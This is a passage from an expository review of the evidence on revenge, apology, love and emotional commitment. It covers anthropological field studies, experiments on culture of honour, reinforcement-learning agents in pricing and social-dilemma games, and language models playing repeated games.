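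Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found in 2009 that people thought an apology more sincere if the wrongdoer sacrificed something to make it, as one would expect if insincere people are less willing to make that sacrifice. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir later tested apologies on more than a million Uber customers who had had late rides. An apology with a $5 coupon increased customers' spending on later rides the most. An apology alone had little effect, and repeated apologies could be worse than not apologizing.

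An apology without compensation can still work when forgiving carries little risk. In 2010 Johannes Abeler and colleagues reported an experiment in which a seller on eBay asked dissatisfied customers to withdraw a bad rating. About 45% did so after an apology, compared with less than a quarter of those offered a few euros instead. Unlike trusting the same partner again, withdrawing a rating does not expose the customer to another loss.

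An apology can also come too soon. Cynthia McPherson Frantz and Courtney Bennigson found in 2005 that people were more satisfied with a later apology, because by then they had been able to explain how they felt and believed the wrongdoer understood. An immediate apology may look like an attempt to end the conversation.

A wrongdoer's later conduct is better evidence of change than anything they say. In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied a repeated trust game in which the second player first kept the money and then began to return it reliably. The first players gradually trusted their partners again, and faster if the partner had promised to change. But if the partner had lied earlier, trust never fully recovered, even after the partner apologized, made a new promise and returned the money for several rounds.

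## Field evidence on feuds, honour and lasting couples

Laboratory games last minutes and involve small sums. Outside the laboratory, revenge can get people killed and a marriage can last for decades, so any advantage of a vengeful or loving disposition should be visible in how people's lives turn out. Anthropologists have tested this for revenge by counting how many children people have.

### Killers and their children

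The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon based *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) on 23 years of research among the Yanomamö of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil. In the 12 villages he studied, violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men, and people usually explained raids as revenge. They described the bereaved as *hushuwo*, angry and close to violence, and this anger could last for years. After raiders killed the headman of a small village in 1965, his people kept his ashes in gourds. Ten years later they were still raiding the group that had killed him, which by then lived nearly four days' walk away.

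The same village also suffered when it did not retaliate. For about a year after the killing, its men refused to go on raids, and the villagers took refuge with neighbours. The neighbours openly seduced the women and took several by force, correctly predicting that the men would do nothing. The village recovered its independence only after it began raiding. This is a single case, but it fits the prediction of the commitment theory.

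A Yanomamö man who had taken part in a killing went through a purification ceremony and was then called an *unokai*. Chagnon found that 137 unokais averaged 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, while 243 other men averaged 1.59 children and 0.63 wives.

Much of this threefold difference in children comes from age. More than half of the unokais were over 40, while about a third of the other men were under 25. By Chagnon's figures, the other men would have averaged about 3 children if they had been as old as the unokais, and the unokais' advantage would have been about 1.6 to 1. Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, gets almost the same ratio for men over 25. He also points out that Chagnon repeatedly described the threefold difference as one between men of the same age.

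Ferguson argues that the remaining advantage disappears too. Chagnon's oldest age group spans more than 30 years, so the unokais in it may have been older than the other men. The anthropologist Douglas Fry calculated that correcting for age removes 56% of the original advantage, and that also correcting for headmen, who usually have several wives, could remove all of it. In Chagnon and Fry (2011), *The discussion*, Chagnon objects that Fry assumed ages were spread evenly within each group, when Chagnon had estimated them by eye, mostly in round numbers. Ferguson puts the true advantage at about 13%, but he applies Fry's correction to a figure already adjusted for age, so he seems to count part of the age effect twice.

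When Chagnon removed the 13 headmen, the advantage remained statistically significant except among men aged 31 to 40. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* adds that 12 of these headmen were killers. If killing helps a man become headman, leaving headmen out hides one way it benefits him.

A more serious problem is that Chagnon counted only living fathers, and killers may die younger. In his data, unokais over 40 averaged 6.99 children and those in their thirties 2.83, while other men over 40 averaged 4.19. Even if all the other men lived past 40, about two thirds of unokais would have to die in their thirties to lose their advantage on average. But if the true advantage is much smaller than in these figures, far fewer deaths would cancel it. Ferguson found that six of eight known war leaders died in war. Chagnon had already argued that most victims of recent killings were women or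 men under 30, few of whom were likely to have been unokais. Neither man had the complete life histories needed to settle the question.

Even if unokais did have more children, that doesn't show that vengefulness deterred anyone. Unokais had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men. Chagnon suggests that deterrence would protect a killer's whole kin group, including the men who never killed, so it would not show up in this comparison. He attributes the unokais' extra children mainly to their greater success in finding wives, either by force or because families preferred them as husbands. Unokai status is also not a measure of vengefulness, because everyone who shot an arrow into a victim had to go through the ceremony, and some killings arose from sexual jealousy.

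### Fierce warriors and successful raiders

Stephen Beckerman and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid these problems in a study of the Waorani of Ecuador, who numbered about 500 at their first peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958. They interviewed 121 elders and compiled the raiding histories of 95 warriors. According to the blog Singing to the Plants (2009), they included both dead and living men and ranked them by how many raids they had joined. In every age group, the fiercest warriors had the lowest reproductive success. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* reports that aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and that fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

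Beckerman and colleagues suggest that Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which warriors could marry and raise children, while Waorani wars had none. The Waorani tried to wipe out the other side, and sometimes started new killings over events from their grandparents' time. This fits the models in which vengefulness does worse as it becomes more common. But the explanation compares only two societies, which Beckerman's team and Chagnon measured in different ways. The Waorani study also compares fiercer warriors with milder ones, so it cannot show how a man known never to avenge anything would have fared. Chagnon thought that moderate violence served men better than either extreme.

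In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men among the Nyangatom, herders in East Africa. Among the 91 younger men, those who raided more did not have more wives or children. But among the 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more of both. Nyangatom men pay for marriages in livestock, and young raiders give most captured animals to older relatives, who may help them marry years later. Raiders therefore seem to benefit from the livestock they steal. A calm man could raid for cattle just as profitably as an angry one, so these results provide little evidence about emotional commitment.

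Revenge is also more negotiable than the story of the ashes suggests. Ferguson argues that Yanomamö villages pursued, postponed or dropped it depending on their access to steel tools and other Western goods. In the region with the best records, most killings did not lead to deadly retaliation. The Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa recalled that enemies who had wanted revenge for years made peace once the most aggressive warriors on both sides were dead, and that people then looked forward to trading.

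### Herders, insults and homicide

A reputation for revenge should be most useful where property is easy to steal and the law is weak. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this idea to explain why white men in the American South killed more often than those in the North. In a culture of honour, a man loses his standing if he does not answer an insult or threat, with violence if necessary. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern version to herders from Scotland and Ireland. *Psychocultural Mechanisms of the Propensity toward Criminal Homicide* explains that a few thieves can take a whole herd overnight, whereas crops are hard to steal in quantity.

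Suppose a herder with 50 cattle has a 10% chance each year of losing them all to thieves, and a fierce reputation would deter the thieves. The reputation is worth an average of 5 cattle a year. If the police recovered four fifths of stolen cattle, it would be worth only 1, which may be less than he loses by fighting to maintain it.

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested how northern and southern male students at the University of Michigan reacted to insults. An assistant bumped into students in a corridor and swore at them. Observers judged 85% of the insulted southerners to be more angry than amused, compared with 35% of the northerners. In another experiment, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. In a third, a very large man walked towards the student down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when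 he was about nine feet away, but insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

The students who held their ground did so against a man who had not insulted them, so they were not taking revenge. They may have been angry at everyone, or trying to recover their standing. They were also living in the North, so the reaction did not depend on having southern neighbours.

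The South's higher homicide rate came from killings that grew out of arguments, not from those committed during other crimes such as robbery. This supports Nisbett and Cohen, because a generally more violent region should have more of both kinds. The evidence for a link to herding is weaker. In 2000 Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin reanalysed the comparison between herding and farming counties and argued that it did not hold up once they better accounted for poverty among white residents.

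Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, found that the presence of Scots-Irish settlers in the 18th century predicts more homicide today, especially by white offenders, but only in the South and in other places where institutions had been weak. The influence of the settlers' culture has faded as southern institutions have become more like northern ones. This is better evidence for the theory than a simple difference between North and South, because the presence of the same settlers does not predict more homicide where the law was stronger.

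Related attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them. *Migration and the persistence of violence* compared Americans from states with high and low historical homicide rates. Those from the more violent states saw more danger around them and were more inclined to trust family over the police. Both tendencies were about as strong in people who had moved away as in those who had stayed. The link between coming from a historically violent state and owning a gun mainly for protection was less than half as strong in movers.

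Other parts of Southern history could explain some of this. *Historical prevalence of slavery predicts contemporary American gun ownership* found that past slavery predicted a county's gun ownership more than three times as strongly as rugged land, the researchers' proxy for herding. That study measured gun ownership rather than revenge. In 2021, Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested the link between herding and revenge more directly and found that people around the world whose ancestors depended more on herding were more willing to take revenge.

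### Does the community make the commitment?

In *Norms of Revenge* (1990), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people in feuding societies often take revenge because others will shame them if they don't. In Albania, a host might half-fill the coffee cup of a man who had left a relative unavenged and pass it to him under his leg. Christopher Boehm's research, cited in *Honor in the Wild*, shows that a man in Montenegro had to take vengeance to keep a decent social position. Such a man might avenge his brother without feeling any anger. His commitment would then be objective in Fessler and Quintelier's sense, because the penalty for backing out comes from other people.

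Chagnon's observations support Elster. Yanomamö men who repeatedly dropped out of raids faced insults and ridicule, and other men pursued their wives. In 1987 a young man who had learned about police and laws in the territorial capital urged the governor to send them to his people, so that they would no longer have to fight wars of revenge. Many of his relatives had killed and been killed, and he did not want to take part in the violence.

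The community also has a reason to apply this pressure. Suppose a man loses 10 by taking revenge, and the group's fierce reputation then benefits him and each of his 19 relatives by 2. He loses 8 overall, but his relatives gain 38 between them. They therefore benefit from shaming him into taking revenge, and they lose almost nothing by ridiculing him.

The philosopher Tamler Sommers replies in *The two faces of revenge* (2009) that emotions and norms work together. Anger motivates people to retaliate, but self-interest can weaken that motive before they act, and norms of honour make them more likely to follow through. Yanomamö practice fits this account well. On the eve of a revenge raid, women drank some of the dead man's ashes to make the raiders *hushuwo* (angry) and strengthen their resolve. There would have been little need for this if the threat of ridicule had been enough on its own.

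People sometimes act on these feelings when those around them have not asked them to. Chagnon describes men who lived in a different village from their close relatives. If their fellow villagers killed one of these relatives, a man might leave his wife and return to his original group to seek revenge, or stay and secretly hate the killers. Some people in laboratory experiments also gave up money without any social pressure, through refusals that nobody else could observe, though anger may explain only part of this. Sommers's reply still concedes that if anger needs norms to sustain it, it is only part of the commitment device, at least for revenge that takes months and may kill the avenger.

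### Love and the alternatives

Love could work as a commitment device in every society only if people everywhere can feel it. In 1992 the anthropologists William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer searched accounts of 166 societies for signs of romantic love, such as love songs, stories of longing or couples who eloped. They found at least one sign in 147 societies, or 89%, and thought that ethnographers had probably overlooked romantic love in most of the others. This is strong evidence against the idea that Europeans invented romantic love. But a single love song was enough for a society to count, so the survey doesn't show how common love was or whether it kept couples together.

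Gian Gonzaga, Dacher Keltner and colleagues tested the link between love and commitment in 2001 by filming couples in conversation. Partners who felt more love during these conversations smiled, nodded and leaned towards each other more. Both the feeling and these gestures were associated with greater trust and more constructive handling of conflict. The gestures could help a partner recognise love, but the couples already knew each other, so the study does not show that people could detect love before deciding whether to commit.

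In 2008 Gonzaga, Martie Haselton and colleagues asked people in relationships to choose a photograph of an attractive stranger and then try not to think about that person. Those who wrote about their love for their partner thought of the stranger less often than those who wrote about sexual desire for their partner, and remembered fewer details of the stranger's attractiveness. The same year, Jon Maner, David Rouby and Gonzaga found that thinking about love also made people in relationships pay less attention to attractive faces in the first moments of seeing them.

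These experiments show that love can reduce interest in alternatives, at least for a few minutes. In the partner-search model, love has to do this for years, and the alternatives are people who are available. Rowland Miller found in 1997 that students who spent longer looking at pictures of attractive people were more likely to have broken up two months later. But people in failing relationships have more reason to look around, so problems in the relationship could have caused the longer looking.

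The little evidence on reproduction is uncertain in the same way. In 2017, Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues reported that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who felt more committed to their partners had more children. Commitment may have helped them raise a family, but having children together may equally have made them more committed.

Illness is a harder test of the theory. Michael Glantz and colleagues reported in 2009 on 515 married patients with a brain tumour, another cancer or multiple sclerosis. About 12% separated or divorced, 21% when the wife was ill and 3% when the husband was. Most couples stayed together, as the theory predicts. But the researchers did not measure love, and healthy partners could also have stayed because of marriage vows, shared property, children or fear of what others would think.

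## Training experiments with reinforcement learners

Experiments with reinforcement learners come closer to isolating one motive's effect. Researchers cannot remove a couple's other reasons for staying together to see whether love alone would be enough, but they can decide what agents are rewarded for, read what the agents have learned, and replay a single moment with one action changed. If agents rewarded only with money or points begin to retaliate, training alone has produced the retaliation. Other researchers add something like envy or guilt to the reward, which shows what such a motive does once an agent has it, but not whether it would have arisen by itself.

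### How a pricing algorithm learns to start a price war

Much of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for every action in every situation, how much reward will follow in the long run. After each action, it corrects one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight given to new experience, and δ is the weight of future rewards relative to present ones.

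Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and a seller's estimate for cutting its price is 10. The seller cuts its price and earns 1. If the rival does not react and the next situation is also worth 10, the estimate rises to 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 9.5), or about 10.08. If the rival starts a price war and the next situation is worth only 8, the estimate falls to 9.79. After enough price wars, some other action has a higher estimate and the seller stops undercutting.

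The rival learns to start price wars by the same rule. Except when it experiments at random, it responds to a price cut by lowering its own price only if that action has the highest value in its table. A Q-learner can therefore sacrifice immediate profit, but it does not choose an action that it estimates to be worse overall. If it retaliates when doing so cannot bring a later gain, its estimates must be wrong or out of date.

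Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices and saw only the prices from the previous round, so its table had 3,375 entries. The agents could not communicate, and they experimented less as training went on. Over 1,000 runs with the main settings, their profits ended up on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

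The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent lowered its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other agent dropped its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first agent's long-run profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

Two other results suggested that the price war was a punishment. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further, which Calvano and colleagues thought would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their earlier prices.

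The agents never learned to punish a price cut forever. Both experiment during training, so each eventually undercuts the other by chance. These accidental cuts favour brief retaliation, because two agents that punished forever would then be stuck with low prices.

### Is the price war a punishment?

Training took about 850,000 rounds on average with typical settings, which is almost a century if prices change once an hour, as they do at German petrol stations. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) concluded that this kind of algorithm gives no reason for alarm. The later journal version adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which would suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

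Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, answers part of this objection with a more modern algorithm that updates its estimates for many prices at once. It needed about 50,000 rounds, or six years of hourly prices. But profits rose only about 30% of the way to the monopoly level, and 36% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable. That figure may overstate how much punishment the agents had learned, because 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could add little profit.

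The time needed matters a great deal to competition authorities, but less to the question of whether retaliation can emerge at all. The more serious criticism there concerns what sets off the price war. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies with no system of reward and punishment can produce the same pattern of falling and recovering prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that the agents also start price wars when a rival raises its price. A price rise helps the other seller, so the agents respond to favours as well as injuries, whereas anger is typically a response to injury.

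In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and then switched learning off. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the other lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. When they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still lowered its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible combinations of prices eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance. This also weakens the argument from small price cuts, since a pair can pass through low prices on its way back without either agent punishing the other.

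The price wars deterred the simplest kind of cheating, a one-round price cut, which was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each agent's fixed partner, it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The agents kept their prices high because they had never tried the profitable deviations. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan still gained 10.4%. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a common distinction between genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms merely fail to find profitable undercutting. The pairs fell somewhere between the two.

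The agents also responded badly to real threats. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a programmed opponent that cooperated until the agent undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut the opponent, and they never restored cooperation. The researchers were able to write proper punishment strategies by hand into tables of the same size as the agents' tables, so limited table size was not the cause.

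When Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test, which kept learning switched off, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. A person known for a bad temper can take that reputation into the next negotiation, but these agents lost most of their coordination when they met a new partner.

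The experiments did not test unprofitable retaliation, because the game had no last round. An agent with learning switched off would start a price war even if the market were about to close, because its table has no entry for closing time. This is persistence of a sort, but the agent does not reconsider its strategy and then choose to keep it. When Calvano and colleagues left learning on for the rematched pairs, the agents changed their strategies and converged in less than a tenth of the original training time.

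*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found that algorithms can sustain high prices without reacting to the rival. After cutting its price, such an agent punishes itself with a period of low profits. This self-punishment is no more like guilt than the price wars are like anger, because it does not depend on harm to the rival.

### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that prices can stay high even if neither seller's algorithm contains a threat. In their model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller then chooses a pricing policy, which can be as simple as drawing prices from a fixed distribution.

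Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for customers who will pay up to 10 euros and buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 10 in half the rounds and 4 in the other half, whatever the first one does. If the first seller charges just under 4, it makes the sale in every round and averages almost 4. If it charges just under 10, it makes the sale in only half the rounds but averages almost 5, so it learns to charge the higher price. The second seller makes the sale in the remaining rounds and averages 2. Customers pay about 7 on average, though competition would normally push the price close to zero.

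The second seller ignores its rival, so it cannot be threatening anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute the high prices to commitment, because a seller that deploys an algorithm binds itself to that algorithm's future choices, at least for a while. Schelling's buyer bound himself with a bet for a similar reason. High prices are therefore weak evidence of retaliation, and an algorithm can commit its owner without anything resembling an emotion.

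### Why independent learners often defect

The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes it easier to see what agents have learned, because each has only two actions. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two cooperators lose 1 each per round and two defectors lose 2 each. If only one agent defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3.

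Early in training, an agent's partner acts roughly at random. If the partner cooperates half the time whatever the agent does, the agent loses an average of 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both agents begin to defect more. They never meet a partner that reliably returns cooperation, so they cannot learn that cooperating with one would be better. In the experiments, agents that treated each other as a fixed part of the environment ended up losing 1.98 points per round, almost as much as if they had always defected.

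However, such learners do not always defect. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in 12 versions of the game. People cooperated more than Q-learners with standard settings in all 12, but these Q-learners also cooperated often when future rounds mattered a lot and the payoff from mutual cooperation was high. The gap was largest in a version with intermediate values, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners less than 1%. Q-learners that experimented far more during training cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions most favourable to cooperation.

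People often played grim trigger, a strategy of never cooperating again after a defection, while algorithms trained with a single partner hardly ever learned it. Grim trigger became common when Kasberger and colleagues rematched the algorithms within larger groups during training. Whether an agent learns lasting retaliation may therefore depend more on whom it meets in training than on its learning rule.

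Many algorithms instead learned win-stay lose-shift, in which an agent cooperates only if both players did the same thing in the previous round. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful pricing algorithms also learn this strategy. If one of two such agents defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, which looks like a brief punishment followed by forgiveness. But an agent using this strategy also defects again after exploiting a cooperative partner. Because it defects after any mismatch, whoever was at fault, its behavior is a poor analogue of anger.

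### Learning to influence another learner

Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", to get agents out of mutual defection. An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy to increase its expected reward against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its reward after the partner's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

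Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. The partner changes its policy in the direction that increases V₂, which depends on θ₁. If the first agent returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, the partner's next step will be towards cooperation. That step benefits the first agent, so LOLA strengthens that agent's tendency to reciprocate.

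In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agents lost only 1.06 per round. Foerster and colleagues estimated an 81% probability that these agents played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Retaliation emerged from the agents' self-interest and a built-in assumption that the partner was learning, without any instruction to reciprocate.

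These agents could also read their partner's exact parameters, which no human negotiator can do. In a second game, agents collected red and blue coins, and each lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read their partner's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer its policy from its behaviour. Observability made a large difference, as it does in the models of commitment, although here agents observed how a partner would learn rather than how angry it would get.

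LOLA's retaliation is strategic by design. If the partner's learning rate, η, is zero, the agent can't gain anything by influencing what the partner learns. The formula then becomes that of an ordinary learner, which retaliates only if doing so increases its own expected reward against the partner's current policy. A trained agent with learning switched off might still copy a defection in the last round, but only because it has no information that the game is ending.

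### From reciprocity to extortion

An agent that can influence its partner's learning can also use that influence to take more than an equal share. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent lost 1.28 per round and its partner lost 1.54, both smaller losses than under mutual defection. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method, notes that earlier researchers called this behaviour "arrogant" because a LOLA agent assumes it can shape its partner without having to adapt in turn.

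Suppose an agent cooperates in two rounds out of three as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. A partner that always cooperates loses (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.67 per round, which is better than losing 2 under constant defection. The extorting agent loses only (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. A partner that learns from its rewards will give in, just as a selfish proposer gives in to a committed responder.

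Recent experiments suggest that two agents that make such demands of each other can end up cooperating, even though they seem bound for the deadlock that Schelling described. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed a method that takes the other agents' learning into account without LOLA's second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy experience. Their agents use long records of past play that contain traces of how others are learning. The paper also offers an explanation of when self-interested agents of this kind come to cooperate, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

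*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains agents without building in any model of how their partners learn. The agents train against a mixture of other learners and simple opponents. Because these partners differ so much, the agents learn to work out during a game whom they are playing and to adapt without changing their underlying parameters. This is called in-context learning.

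To study the steps of this process separately, the researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's adaptability to extort an unfair share of the gains from cooperation. When two agents started with these extortionate policies and trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

Schelling's deadlock arises when neither side can give way, but these agents adapt to pressure even while they apply it. Their cooperation is a poor example of emotional commitment, because an agent that always stuck to its demands would lack the flexibility that gets the pair out of conflict. Still, purely self-interested agents can come to reciprocate in this way without a designer's sense of fairness or access to each other's parameters.

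### Agents with built-in envy

Designers can also give agents a motive directly. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues did so in 2018 with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed as an explanation of human behaviour. In a group of N agents, agent i learns to maximise:

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

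Here rᵢ is the agent's own recent reward, rⱼ is another agent's, and the sums run over all the other agents. α measures how much the agent dislikes having less than others, which resembles envy, and β measures how much it dislikes having more, which is closer to guilt. This α is unrelated to the learning rate.

Groups of five agents played two games. In the clean-up game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, but every agent would prefer to pick apples while others clean. In the harvest game, apples grow back faster where more remain, so picking too many can destroy the supply permanently. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

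Purely selfish learners did badly in both games. In the clean-up game, a dislike of having more than others worked better than envy, because it gave apple pickers an immediate reason to do some of the cleaning. In the harvest game, envy led agents to fine those who picked too much, and a single envious agent could be enough to preserve the apples.

Envy of this kind can produce unprofitable retaliation. In a simplified example with two agents, suppose α is 1, β is 0, and the agents have earned 2 and 6. The poorer agent's utility is 2 − 4 = −2. If it pays 1 to fine the other 50, they have 1 and −44, and its utility rises to 1. It gains this utility even if it imposes the fine in the last moment of the last game, when nobody can learn from the punishment. Recalculating would not change its choice, because it prefers the outcome in which both are poorer.

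The same agent would accept a low offer in the impunity game, as most of Buskens and colleagues' participants did, because refusing would only widen the payoff gap.

Envy has a different trigger from anger, though. The formula gives an agent an incentive to fine any agent that has more, even one that was just lucky or worked harder. In the harvest game, the richest agent has often picked too much, so the results do not distinguish envy from a response to wrongdoing.

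The envious agent's α is also invisible to the other agents. They learn to hold back because they are fined repeatedly during training, and a newcomer could not foresee the first fine. The group's success also doesn't show that envy benefits the envious agent, which gives up reward to fine others while everyone shares the apples. In 2019 Jane Wang, Hughes and colleagues let an evolutionary process choose the agents' internal rewards in games of this kind. Cooperation could emerge, but only if they made selection act on more than individual success.

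### Built-in guilt and enforcement of rules

In 2020 Dung Nguyen and colleagues added guilt to reinforcement learners. Their agents estimate what a partner expects and lose utility if they fall short of it, similar to Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model. The researchers tested the agents in the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone.

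Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. An agent that thinks its partner has an even chance of hunting the stag expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so it hunts the hare. Now suppose the partner is equally unsure about the agent. A partner who hunts the stag expects 2 but gets nothing if the agent hunts the hare. If the agent has guilt sensitivity θ, guilt then lowers its payoff by 2θ. Since the agent thinks there is an even chance that its partner will hunt the stag, the hare is worth 3 − ½ × 2θ, or 3 − θ, so an agent with θ above 1 hunts the stag.

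Nguyen and colleagues found that guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate efficiently in stag hunt games, where ordinary learners could get stuck hunting hare. The stag hunt is an easier test than the prisoner's dilemma because neither hunter gains by abandoning the stag once both expect cooperation. Guilt helps the agents reach cooperation, and self-interest can then sustain it. This kind of guilt would still restrain an agent in the last round, but only partners who had already dealt with that agent could count on it.

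Agents can also learn to punish others for breaking a rule. In a 2022 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues, agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous but caused harm only after a delay. When eating the poisonous berries was taboo, an agent that ate one became visibly marked, and other agents earned a reward for punishing it. The agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved learning further, because it gave the agents more practice in enforcing and obeying rules.

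This punishment has a clear trigger and doesn't depend on any injury to the punisher. But because the designers reward it directly, punishing is in the agent's immediate interest and would continue even in a last round. The agents had to learn when and whom to punish, but the designers supplied the motive. Other researchers likewise supplied the motive when they programmed agents to punish broken agreements in the board game Diplomacy. The mark identifies the rule-breaker and not the enforcer, so an agent about to eat a forbidden berry can foresee punishment only if it has learned how the others usually behave.

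## Language models in repeated and bargaining games

A language model can play a game it wasn't trained to play if a researcher describes the rules and earlier moves in a prompt and asks for the next move. Its training text included many stories of revenge and forgiveness as well as textbooks on game theory, so a model that punishes a defector could be imitating either. Small games leave less room for plots and threats than Diplomacy or a simulated nuclear crisis, but their payoffs are exact and researchers can change one condition at a time.

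### GPT-4 and the single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programmed opponents. The prompt gave the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves and used the neutral names F and J for the two options. In the prisoner's dilemma, one programmed opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Renaming or reordering the options made no difference, nor did changing the payoffs from points to dollars or coins.

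Either a grudge or a calculation of payoffs would explain why GPT-4 kept defecting after its opponent defected once. The opponent otherwise cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned more in every round. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, including the first, before the opponent had defected.

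GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. An angry person might forgive a mistake, as in the version of the frustration model where blame depends on intentions. But a strategic player also has a reason to forgive, because someone who defected by accident will probably return cooperation.

The study tested GPT-4, which was already old when the study appeared in 2025, and allowed it only a one-letter answer with no written reasoning. The results are therefore poor evidence about current agents.

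### Newer models after a defection

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows and is shared equally, so each player earns more by paying nothing. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

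Newer models also retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77.5% and 2.8%. These figures cannot establish that either model holds a grudge, although Affonso calls the Claude model a strict reciprocator and the Gemini model a grudge-holder. A tit-for-tat player also defects right after a defection, but it cooperates again as soon as the opponent has cooperated. A test for a grudge has to check whether the model keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating, as Akata's team did. The gap between 4.5% and 2.8% is also small, given that the models met each programmed opponent only once per game.

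The models differed more in the tenth round, which the prompt had told them would be the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

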